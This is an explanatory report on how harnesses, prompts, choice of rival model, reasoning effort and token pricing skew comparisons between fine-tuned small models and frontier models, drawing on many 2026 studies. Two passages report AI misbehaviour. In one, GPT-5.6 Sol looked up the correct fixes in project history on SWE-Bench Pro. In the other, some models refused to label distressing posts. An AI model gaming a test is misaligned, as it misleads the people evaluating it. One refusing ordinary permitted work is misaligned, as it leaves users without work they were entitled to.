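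Other fixed conditions also lowered the large models' scores. On a collection of passages from novels, the best tuned model for literary text scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324. An older model, GPT-4o, had labelled that collection. Its instructions allowed 48 relations, but it also used 90 labels that weren't on the list, which a model could learn only from training examples. When Christou and Tsoumakas counted only the relations on the list, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.440 while the tuned model's barely changed. GPT-5.4 also gave an answer outside the allowed set for 13% of the literary cases, which a harness that forces a valid label would have prevented.

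The shared prompt also lowered the tuned models' scores. It listed every allowed label, which the large models needed but the tuned models had already learned. Without the list, the tuned models scored 3.2 points higher on average.

Christou and Tsoumakas are careful to claim only that tuning for the task let small models win under this protocol, not that small models are intrinsically stronger. Because every model answered in a few tokens, the protocol couldn't measure how many reasoning tokens a small tuned model saves, which is the saving most people want from one.

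### A harness that suits one model

In an agent, the harness has far more influence than a prompt and a cap. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured that influence by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness, also called a scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of them, three times each, in three harnesses. In the first, called ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second assigns the roles of planner, actor and rater to separate calls of the same model. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

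On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points, so an untraced bug in the harness can considerably change a model's apparent ability. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points.

Starace had predicted, before collecting the data, that more capable models would depend less on the harness. But among the Claude models, Opus, the strongest, gained the most from a structured harness on the harder questions. The harness with separate roles beat ReAct for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with a plan written in advance, and that pairing was the most accurate on the harder questions and the cheapest at both difficulty levels. So no single harness would have been fair to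 every model. Part of the gap between harnesses comes from tools, since the ReAct harness had a different set from the other two. All the models also ran with reasoning off, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use.

*How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of search agents, reports real numbers for a comparison close to the one in the invented table. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs to know. The researchers built a harness called H-Search that tracks the search plan, the candidate documents, the earlier steps and the remaining budget, and passes on only what matters for the next decision. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, to work inside it. During training, a frozen copy of the model received extra information, such as which evidence was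 still missing, and the model being trained learned to match the copy's choices.

They measured recall, the share of the documents needed for an answer that the agent found, and averaged it over five sets of questions. Search-R1 is an older harness for the same kind of work:

| Model | Harness | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Search-R1 | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | H-Search | 76.3% |
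| Qwen3.6-27B, trained | H-Search | 79.8% |
| GLM-5.2, untrained | H-Search | 83.1% |

The trained 27-billion-parameter model beat GLM-5.2, which has 27.5 times as many parameters, by 7.8 points when GLM-5.2 ran in Search-R1. When GLM-5.2 ran in H-Search, it won by 3.3 points without any training. The training itself added 3.5 points. The apparent value of fine-tuning therefore depends on the comparison, and the 7.8-point lead is due mainly to the harness. Wang and colleagues note that this comparison combines the effects of backbone, harness and training.

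In their results, the gain from training also varied with the token budget. With reasoning off and at most 8 rounds of searching instead of 20, the same model's recall was 65.5% before training and 71.4% after. That is a gain of 5.9 points, compared with 3.5 with the larger budget. Reasoning and extra rounds raised the untrained model's recall by almost 11 points, about twice what training added with the smaller budget. Training would therefore help a firm more if it can't afford the larger budget.

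Among the large models, H-Search raised GLM-5.2 by 11 points but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by only 1. The trained model has 27 billion parameters, well above the size limit for a small model, so the study is better evidence about how to compare models than about small models.

A harness can hold back the small model instead. In an ordinary tool-calling agent, the model decides every step, including routine ones such as whether to retry after an error. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the routine decisions into code in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*. They began with a bare program that could call the model and the tools but had no strategy. When the program failed on training tasks, another language model looked at which functions had run and rewrote them. The researchers kept a batch of changes only if success on a separate set of tasks didn't fall.

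On WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the resulting harnesses succeeded 44.7% to 45.3% of the time, whether the model had 4 billion or 120 billion parameters. The tool-calling agent succeeded 6.7% of the time with the 4-billion-parameter model. Someone who tried that model only in the tool-calling agent would have concluded that it was useless without heavy tuning, but with a better harness and the same weights, it did as well as a model 30 times its size.

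On two benchmarks, Li and colleagues also cut the cost of running the agent by 74% to 99% compared with tool calling, not counting the cost of the model that rewrote the code. They improved the harness using tasks of the same kind as the test, so in a sense they tuned the code instead of the weights. A firm with plenty of training tasks could do either, but a comparison that keeps the harness fixed leaves out tuning the code. The same uncertainty applies to Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tests, which used one harness for every model.

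### A prompt that suits one model

Even when the harness is little more than a prompt, changing the prompt can produce a gain that looks like the result of fine-tuning. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) studied a model that screens queries before they reach a larger system. The model assigns each query to law, finance or healthcare, or rejects it as unsafe or off-topic. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid queries and its accuracy on queries it should reject.

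They tried four prompts on seven small models without changing any weights. One was an ordinary instruction. Another put the instruction into a fixed format with a named field for the answer, and a third added worked examples that a program had picked from 30 labelled queries. The last came from GEPA, a method that improves prompts by a kind of evolution. A larger model, here GPT-5.4, writes revised versions, and the method keeps those that do well on labelled examples. These are the scores for four of the seven models:

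| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fixed format | Worked examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Tiny (7B) | 54.3 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | 90.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |

With the ordinary prompt, Granite rejected nearly everything. It turned away 99.8% of the bad queries but sent only 37% of the valid ones to the right place. Adding a fixed format to the prompt raised its score by almost 29 points. A firm that tuned Granite and compared the result with the ordinary prompt would have credited the training with a gain that a few lines of text could deliver. In the invented table, the untuned small model scores 55, about what Granite got. A better prompt might have raised that to 80, which would have removed most of the 27-point gain from tuning.

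For Qwen3.5 2B, every alternative to the ordinary prompt scored worse, so a firm can't make the comparison fair by giving all the models the same sophisticated prompt. GEPA wasn't the best method for any of the seven models, though Šléher and colleagues ran it on its lightest setting with 130 examples, and each score comes from a single run. The best small model with worked examples almost matched Gemma 3 27B, which scored 96.0 with the ordinary prompt. But Gemma wasn't tested with the improved prompts, so this comparison is also flawed because it tunes only one side.

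Tuning can also tie a model to the prompt it saw in training. Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026), in *VeriInteresting*, tested 18 models at writing Verilog, the language in which engineers describe digital circuits. Other researchers had tuned four of them for Verilog. Besides a plain prompt, Collini and colleagues used a structured one with a set format for input and output, and a two-stage version in which the model first rewrites the specification and then writes the code. Each could also ask for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the change from the plain prompt, in percentage points, in the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, on a benchmark called VeriThoughts:

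| Model | Structured | Structured, step by step | Rewritten | Rewritten, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriThoughts-7B (tuned for Verilog) | −16.6 | −27.8 | −25.3 | −39.4 |
| VeriThoughts-14B (tuned for Verilog) | −28.5 | −34.7 | −29.4 | −32.8 |
| VeriReason-7B (tuned for Verilog) | +2.2 | +6.2 | −38.3 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +2.3 | +6.5 | +7.6 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.1 | 0.0 | −5.1 | −5.6 |

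With the plain prompt, the two VeriThoughts models were among the best open models. Under every other prompt, they lost 17 to 39 points. Collini and colleagues think supervised tuning reduced the models' general ability to follow instructions. VeriReason, whose developers added reinforcement learning on the results of circuit simulations, lost many points under only one of the four.

Christou and Tsoumakas found the same dependence in relation extraction. Their models with under a billion parameters averaged 0.778 when the prompts included two worked examples in both training and testing. Without the examples at test time, the same models averaged 0.373, well below the 0.647 of models trained and tested without examples.

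Changing only the backbone can therefore make tuning look worthless. If a firm swaps a tuned small model into a system with an elaborate prompt written for a large model, the small model may fail only because the prompt is unfamiliar. A plain prompt can instead bias the comparison in favor of the tuned model, because some large models do better with more guidance. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8 points on Collini and colleagues' other benchmark when it rewrote the specification first and reasoned step by step.

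Collini and colleagues also ran GEPA on a cheap commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, and on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and concluded that optimising prompts can narrow the gap between general models and tuned ones. They advise firms that must keep designs in-house to run the largest model their hardware allows, try the prompting options first, and then match the size of the tuned model to the amount of data. The commercial models they tested are all well behind those of December 2026, so the advice may stay useful longer than the scores.

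### The choice of rival

Besides choosing prompts and a harness, a firm has to choose a model to compare the tuned model against. Kermani and colleagues tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to find social media posts by people with anxiety. The tuned model reached an F1 of 0.86, against 0.74 for the same model without tuning. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, later used the same Reddit posts and asked how the tuned model would compare with a frontier model. They expected its lead to shrink but not disappear.

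In this test, a frontier model with no training on the posts had the highest F1, at 0.846. The best tuned small model, an encoder with 110 million parameters, scored 0.831. An encoder reads a text and assigns it to a class without generating any output tokens. The measured benefit of tuning depends on the comparison. A tuned model can score 12 points higher than its own untuned version, but the best one in this test scored 1.5 points lower than the frontier model.

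Huynh and Pham then questioned the test, because it labels posts by the forum they were published in, and 69.3% of the posts labelled as anxiety contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. They deleted the names of all the conditions from the posts and tested again. The drop in score ranged from 8.6 points for the frontier model to 25.4 points for a 3-billion-parameter model tuned with LoRA. The tuned model relied on these names more than a simple word-counting classifier did. An early-warning tool ought to find people who haven't yet put a name to their condition, and the ordinary test overstates how well the tuned model would do that.

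The comparison isn't entirely fair to the tuned 3-billion-parameter model, because it trained on about 10,000 posts while the encoder trained on nearly 30,000. Huynh and Pham also point out that some models decline to answer questions about distressing posts. If the scoring program counts a refusal as a wrong label, the model looks bad at recognising anxiety when the problem is refusal, which a different prompt might fix.

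Christou and Tsoumakas also tested an encoder, RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, which they tuned separately on each benchmark. It averaged 0.826 on the seven general collections, level with the tuned language models and 13 points above GPT-5.4. It had two advantages, since its input marked the type of each name where the data gave one, and it could not produce a label it hadn't trained on. Still, for a job like sorting letters into fixed categories, the relevant comparison for a tuned language model may be a smaller, cheaper model.

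Comparing against the newest large model doesn't solve the problem either, because an older one can score higher. In a test of clarifying questions by He and colleagues, the tuned model led GPT-5.6 Sol by 23 points but the much older GPT-4o by only 17.

### Training that helps one backbone and harms another

Tuning improves both models in the invented table, but that isn't guaranteed. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tuned three backbones to find security flaws in the Linux kernel. They tuned each backbone separately on each of five public datasets of vulnerable and safe code, which gave 15 tuned models. The test had 834 samples, half vulnerable code and half the same code after the fix, so guessing would score 50%. The models could decline to give a verdict, but that counted as an error.

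| Backbone | Untuned | Worst of five tuned versions | Best of five tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9% | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 1.3% | 49.7% |

A team that tuned Qwen3-4B could report a gain of up to 38 points, while a team that tuned Llama would report at least a small loss on every dataset. Qwen3-4B gained because it learned to answer yes or no. It gave a verdict on only about a third of the samples before tuning and on more than three-quarters afterwards, but its answers were no better than guesses. The best score in the study was 52.1%, from an untuned model.

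Fine-tuning lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 by up to 29 points on flaws from 2025, which none of the training data contained. But it made the model better at naming the broad family a flaw belongs to, by 9 to 26 points on every dataset, while Llama got worse on all of them. The Llama model trained on a dataset with only yes-or-no labels lost 49 points on this task.

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that the backbone's existing tendencies matter more than the training data. Some of the models labeled nearly everything vulnerable and others labeled nearly everything safe, and fine-tuning mostly moved the threshold between the two labels. The training settings may also explain part of the result. They used the same LoRA rank, learning rate and other settings for all three backbones without searching for better ones, and these may have suited one model more than the others,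 just as a shared prompt can.

A gain from fine-tuning is specific to the backbone, dataset and task. If a firm replaces its tuned model with a newer base model and repeats the same training, it has to measure the gain again.

### When the swap is the right test

A backbone-only comparison suits a firm that wants to know what will happen if it changes the model in a working system and nothing else. Firms often want to know this, because the harness may have taken a year to build, other systems may depend on its exact output, and nobody plans to rewrite it. For such a firm, how well the large model could do in a different harness doesn't matter, and the +8 in the invented table is the right number.

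A limit can also be a real requirement of the task. Airbnb's time limit for its classifier, for example, leaves no room for long reasoning, so a reasoning cap that would be unfair in a general comparison is appropriate there.

Changing only the backbone also has a methodological advantage. If each model gets its own harness, the result depends on how much work went into each harness, which is hard to equalise. According to Starace, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting the harness for two of the models it tested and less on the others. A vendor testing its own tuned model will naturally work hardest on that model's harness. Using the same harness for every model removes this bias, but introduces another if the harness was originally built for one of them.

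Results from changing only the backbone can't support general claims such as "fine-tuned small models beat large ones at relation extraction" or "this task needs a frontier model". People often make both kinds of claim from such results.

### A fairer design

If the firm that sorts letters hasn't yet committed to a system and wants to know whether fine-tuning is worth it, it can replace the invented numbers in the table with its own.

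The firm first measures the small model before and after tuning, on the same test letters. The untuned version gets the best prompt the firm can find, because otherwise a better prompt alone could have produced some of the measured gain. The tuned version keeps the prompt it was trained with. This comparison isolates the gain from tuning, and it is the one most often missing from published tests of small models against large ones.

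The firm then gives the large model its own harness and prompt, with enough room to reason, and tries several levels of reasoning effort. It should put a similar amount of work into each model, for example two days of an engineer's time or the same number of runs of an automatic prompt optimiser. It also tests the plain prompt, which works best for some models. The firm picks the best setup for each model on a separate set of labelled letters and uses the test set only once, at the end. If the provider allows tuning, or if a large open model is within reach, the firm also includes a tuned large model in the table.

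The fine-tuned model should be compared with more than one alternative. A sensible list might include a current frontier model, a cheaper general model, an untuned small model with a good prompt, and a plain encoder. If the firm already has a system, the table should also include the large model running in that system's harness, labeled as such.

The test also has to be large enough to tell the systems apart. With scores of 82% and 84%, the difference has a standard error of

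√((0.82 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.16) / n)

where n is the number of test letters. For a gap of 2 points to be twice its standard error, n has to be about 2,800. Fewer will do if both models read the same letters and stumble on the same ones, because those letters cancel out. On 500 letters, a 2-point difference in either direction would mean very little.

Training adds randomness that a bigger test set doesn't reduce. Two training runs that differ only in the order of the examples can end with different scores. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each model once, so they don't rank small models that are within about a point of each other, although a 13-point gap is far too big for this randomness to matter. A firm can train the small model three times and report the range. It should also run an agent several times on each task, as Starace did, and count crashes separately from wrong answers, because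 a software fault moved Opus's result by 14 points.

Researchers should also report each run's token counts, split into new input, cached input, reasoning and visible output, and include the tokens used in failed attempts. They should log the exact model version too. Christou and Tsoumakas recorded the tokens for every request to GPT-5.4 but not which version answered or which company's servers it ran on, and they recommend that later studies record both.

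## How many tokens each model uses and what they cost

A small model may write more tokens than a large one. Each of its tokens costs less to produce, but a small model that reasons before it answers can write so many that it loses much of that cost advantage.

In *OckBench* (2026), Du, Kang and colleagues gave 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science to models of many sizes and counted every token they generated, including the reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, got 21.5% right and averaged 116,200 tokens per question. A model from the same family with 397 billion parameters got 67.5% right and averaged 26,200.

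The small model may have done more computation than the large one. The 397-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. If we estimate computation by multiplying the weights used per token by the tokens written, the 9-billion-parameter model did more than twice as much per question. The large model still needs far more memory, so it isn't necessarily cheaper to run.

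The choice of questions makes the gap look wider than usual. Du and colleagues kept questions that were neither trivial nor nearly impossible for a range of models, then picked those where token counts varied most between models. Neither Qwen model was tuned for the test, and a task like sorting letters needs much less reasoning than competition mathematics. In Warner and colleagues' medical comparison, several of the best models used fewer than 500 tokens per question.

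### Why weaker models run long

Much of the length comes from failed attempts. Du and colleagues found that token counts were often large and varied widely on questions that hardly any model solved. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters reasoned and got the answer wrong, some of its responses ran to the maximum length. A model that doesn't find a solution may keep trying new approaches until it reaches the cap, so a firm can pay most for the cases its model gets wrong. Du and colleagues call the extra expense of long, unproductive reasoning the "Overthinking Tax".

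Extra reasoning can be useful or wasteful. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examines a single response in which the word "Wait" marks the points where the model went back to check something. An early "Wait" led the model to notice that it had misread the question, while a late one led it to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens.

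Weaker models also use more tokens, especially on easy tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight proprietary models on 6,627 agent tasks from 54 benchmarks. Three were frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), and the other five were cheaper models from the same companies. The frontier models used 42% as many tokens as the others on the easiest tasks and 61% to 86% as many on the harder half.

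The researchers read through the runs on easy tasks and found that the weaker models misunderstood instructions, repeated tool calls and kept checking results that were already right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this took 6.14 times as many tokens. But a low token count can also mean that a model gave up quickly, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did on difficult tasks.

### What training does to length

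Reinforcement fine-tuning can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the task. Shim and colleagues compared several models with 1.5 billion parameters, all derived from the same family, on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM-Plus contains altered versions of school word problems, and AIME is a hard American competition for high-school students. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the average length of one response:

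| Model | GSM-Plus solved | GSM-Plus tokens | AIME 2024 solved | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen (starting point) | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR (standard reinforcement fine-tuning) | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| LC-R1 (trained to shorten its reasoning) | 79.0% | 546 | 36.0% | 7,972 |
| When2Think (shortening depends on difficulty) | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

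Standard reinforcement fine-tuning more than doubled the length of answers to the school problems but shortened answers to the competition problems by 40%. The competition answers probably got shorter because the starting model failed most of its attempts at those problems, and failed attempts tend to be long. The model already did well on the school problems, and there training seems to have taught it to work more carefully. A firm's routine documents are probably more like the school problems, so the firm should check whether tuning has made the answers longer.

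Shortening everything has its own cost. LC-R1 wrote 44% fewer tokens on the competition problems but solved 10 points fewer of them. Shim and colleagues call this loss on hard cases the "efficiency tax", and designed their reward to avoid it. In their method, a correct answer that uses reasoning earns a small bonus for brevity,

bonus = 0.05 × exp(−αT / τ)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, τ is the average number that a reference model used on the same problem, and α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. Suppose an answer is exactly as long as the reference model's average. If the reference model always solves the problem, the bonus is 0.020, and if it succeeds only one time in eight, the bonus is 0.045. Length therefore costs more reward on easy problems than on hard ones. A correct answer without any reasoning earns the full 0.05.

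On the easiest level of another mathematics test, the trained model wrote 619 tokens instead of 1,199 and was still right 95.8% of the time. But it used more tokens than the starting model on GSM-Plus, and a 7-billion-parameter version used more on the competition problems.

Zeng and colleagues obtained larger savings by treating some tokens as more valuable than others. For each token, they take the log of the probability the model gave it, subtract the average for the whole response and divide by the standard deviation. Stretches of text with high values count as core reasoning, and the rest counts as redundant. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the method penalizes only the redundant tokens when a response exceeds a length limit. One version also gives extra credit to core tokens in correct answers.

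Five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were trained and then tested on four sets of mathematics problems. Their reasoning became 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter, and the change in accuracy ranged from −4.4 to +6.4 points. Qwen-8B originally used 6,252 tokens and scored 61.9%. With one version it used 1,476 tokens and scored 62.7%, and with the other it used 2,313 tokens and scored 68.3%.

The cap on output probably accounts for part of the gain in accuracy. No response could exceed 8,192 tokens, and the untrained Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 on the AIME problems, so it must often have hit the limit before finishing. Training helped it finish. Zeng and colleagues also report that their small model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro when both had similar reasoning budgets, but the large models seem to have been tested under restrictive conditions. Kimi, which has a trillion parameters, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens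 on AIME and solved nothing, which suggests a cap at that length. Like Christou and Tsoumakas's test with a 64-token limit, this one doesn't show how good the large models are.

Merging two models can also shorten the reasoning, without any training. Du and colleagues averaged the weights of two versions of Qwen3-4B, 60% from the one that reasons at length and 40% from the one that answers directly. The merged model wrote 12,092 tokens per question instead of 27,238, and accuracy fell from 22% to 20%.

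### Tuning a model to answer without reasoning

A firm can save far more by training a small model to give only the answer. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble the training data. Ali and Hossain (2026) tested this in *MathShikkha* on Bangla math problems, using four models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They tuned each model twice on the same 1,030 problems, once to write only the answer and once to write reasoning in Bangla first. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for the training examples.

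The versions that reasoned wrote about 380 tokens per problem. The others wrote between 7 and 26. For Qwen2.5-Math, the difference was 383 to 23, or 16.5 times as many. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 291 in-distribution problems, and on up to 432 problems from Bangladeshi school textbooks that weren't part of the training collection:

| Model | In-distribution, answer only | In-distribution, with reasoning | Textbooks, untuned | Textbooks, answer only | Textbooks, with reasoning |
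|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | 49.5 | 47.4 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7B) | 47.1 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 37.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathstral (7B) | 48.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| GanitLLM (4B) | 29.6 | 48.1 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 72.1 |

On in-distribution problems, the extra tokens did not improve the scores of the three 7-billion-parameter models. Their small losses could be due to chance, although a second training run of Qwen2.5-Math showed a clear loss of 11 points. Only GanitLLM gained, by 18.6 points, and it had been by far the weakest at answering directly.

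On the textbook problems, every model scored 20 to 28 points higher when tuned with reasoning than when tuned on answers alone. For three of the four models, most of that gap comes from answer-only tuning, which cut their scores by about 21 or 22 points. Tuning with reasoning left Qwen2.5-Math slightly below its untuned score and raised DeepSeek and GanitLLM by 5 to 7 points. Mathstral gained 24 points from tuning with reasoning and almost nothing from answer-only tuning.

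When the two researchers graded samples by hand, they found the tuned models' reasoning steps no more valid than the untuned models', and 15.4% of the answers they checked in those two groups were right despite faulty reasoning. The answer-only version is better value for a firm whose letters keep arriving in the same form. If the form is likely to change, the extra 360 tokens per letter may be worth paying for.

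### When a lower price means a higher bill

Providers publish prices per token, so buyers tend to choose between models by comparing those prices. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works by running eight reasoning models on 11,872 questions from nine public test sets. They ranked the models by listed price (input price plus output price) and by their actual cost on each test set.

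Eight models make 28 pairs, so nine test sets give 252 comparisons. The model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of them, or 21.8%. In a revised version from May 2026, which covers twelve sets of tasks and includes agents, Chen and colleagues found this in 32% of 336 comparisons.

Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price of $3.50 and GPT-5.2 had one of $15.75, but across all nine test sets Gemini cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527. A competition problem that both models solved by the same method shows why. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens, including reasoning, while Gemini wrote 12,335, nearly all of them reasoning. GPT-5.2's answer cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, and Gemini's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

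Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per test set fell from 6.1 to 1.8, so reasoning tokens account for most of the reversals. Their revised version adds another cause for agents, which is that one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

In the study's largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one test set despite a lower listed price, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Haiku ran with reasoning switched off. On the same test set, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason. The study also ran each model at only one reasoning setting, left out the discount for cached input, and did not account for which answers were correct.

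Models with lower listed prices usually had lower bills. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest listed price of the eight models and the lowest bill on eight of the nine test sets. A large difference in price can outweigh a large difference in tokens, so a model with a lower listed price is more likely to have the higher bill when listed prices are close.

A short trial may not be enough to estimate a bill. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition problems. The longest reasoning on a problem was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times as long. These differences largely average out over thousands of documents, but a firm that tries a model on only twenty letters could get its estimate badly wrong.

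In the agent tests by Shi and colleagues, the frontier models used fewer tokens than the other models at every level of difficulty but cost two to three times as much per attempt. On the easiest tasks they used 42% as many tokens, so they must have cost about five to seven times as much per token. The difference in cost per attempt reached $0.37 on some of the harder tasks. The frontier models' lead in scores was small on tasks that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. It was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, so paying more made the most sense there.

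The bills from OckBench include cases of both kinds. This table shows what each model's output cost for all 200 questions, at prices from May 2026:

| Model | Correct | Tokens per question | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum effort | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 |

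DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 but cost half as much, because its price per token was about one-fiftieth of GPT-5.4's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more expensive model from the same company, cost $12.60 and was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4. The two Claude models had the same price per token, so moving to Opus 4.7 saved money only because its answers were shorter.

### How the effort setting changes the bill

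Sun and colleagues, who found the 42-fold difference in cost between the highest and lowest reasoning effort, also examined why agents cost more at higher effort. They compared costs on the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level in SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. Moving from low to extra-high effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The model reasoned more in each call and made more calls, 28.4 instead of 14.7. Input charges alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

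Models don't reliably solve more tasks at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at high effort and solved five that it had failed. Each agent ran only once per task, so chance may explain much of the difference, but customers also usually run a task once. On SWE-Bench Pro, some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from the model looking up the answer. The project's history contained the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

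Switching reasoning off can make an agent more expensive. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The extra input tokens cost much more than the model saved by not reasoning, so the total cost was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off. Jobs that need only one call, such as sorting a letter, don't have this risk.

The cheapest safe approach in these tests was to try the lowest effort first and rerun the task at the highest effort if a check failed. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. Like escalation between two models, it works only if there is a way to tell that the first attempt failed.

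Comparisons often leave the effort setting unspecified, and the default differs between models. In July 2026, *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that the GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and users can't turn off reasoning in Fable 5. A comparison that uses the default settings therefore runs GPT-5.6 at medium effort and these Claude models at high.

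Explicitly setting a model's effort to its default may change the cost. Moon sent 30 competition problems to Sonnet 5, five times each with effort set to high and five times each with the setting left out, which should be equivalent because high is the default. The explicit requests cost 8.0 cents on average and the others 7.0. Accuracy was 92.7% and 91.3%, respectively, too close to tell apart. The sample is small and the explicit request always went first, so the result may not hold on other tasks, but a firm can easily run the same check on its own tasks.

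Moon's figures also show that the cost varies widely from problem to problem. Fable 5 solved all 30 problems at an average of 21.6 cents, but the median was 10.5 cents and one problem cost $1.99. A budget based on the median would cover only about half of the actual bill. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its default medium effort, solved 28 of the 30 at an average of 2.3 cents.

### Why input tokens dominate in agents

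In a single question, most of the cost is usually output. In an agent, which resends its history with every call, input grows much faster than output. If each of n steps adds s tokens, the total input is

s × n(n + 1) / 2

which means that doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures on SWE-Bench Pro come close to this. Its number of calls rose by a factor of 1.9, which would raise the input by about 3.7, and the input charges rose by a factor of 3.5.

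*Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a study of coding agents, breaks the totals down for one of them. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives these shares at the list prices of Kimi K3:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, low effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost, low effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Share of tokens, maximum effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
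| Share of cost, maximum effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

Input makes up more than 96% of the tokens and about half of the cost. The table implies that an output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached input token and five times as much as a new one. Without caching, nine-tenths of an agent's tokens would cost ten times as much. Total token counts are therefore a poor guide to what agents cost, and a change to the harness that breaks caching can raise the cost more than a change of model.

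Firms that use agents may save the most by making fewer calls. A clearer task description can reduce the number of calls and can also substitute for higher effort. On one of the study's five programming tasks, an agent given the raw bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Given structured descriptions of the same bug, it succeeded 99.6% of the time.

### Comparing token counts across models

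Differences between tokenizers also distort comparisons of token counts, though usually only slightly for English text, code and mathematics. Du and colleagues ran one model's complete output through several common tokenizers and found that the counts differed by at most 10%, far too little to explain a 26-fold gap.

The problem is bigger in languages for which a tokenizer's developers had little text, because the tokenizer splits words in those languages into more tokens. The Bangla reasoning that Ali and Hossain used for training averaged 54 words per problem, and the models trained on it typically wrote 300 to 380 tokens. If the models' explanations are about as long as the training examples, each Bangla word takes between five and seven tokens, though this ratio is exaggerated because formulas without spaces count as one word. An English word usually takes one or two tokens. A firm that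 handles letters in such a language could find that a model with a lower price per token costs more per page, so it should compare the cost of processing a whole letter.

Scores that combine accuracy with length inherit the same difficulty. OckBench's own score is

score = accuracy − 10 × ln(T / 10,000 + 1)

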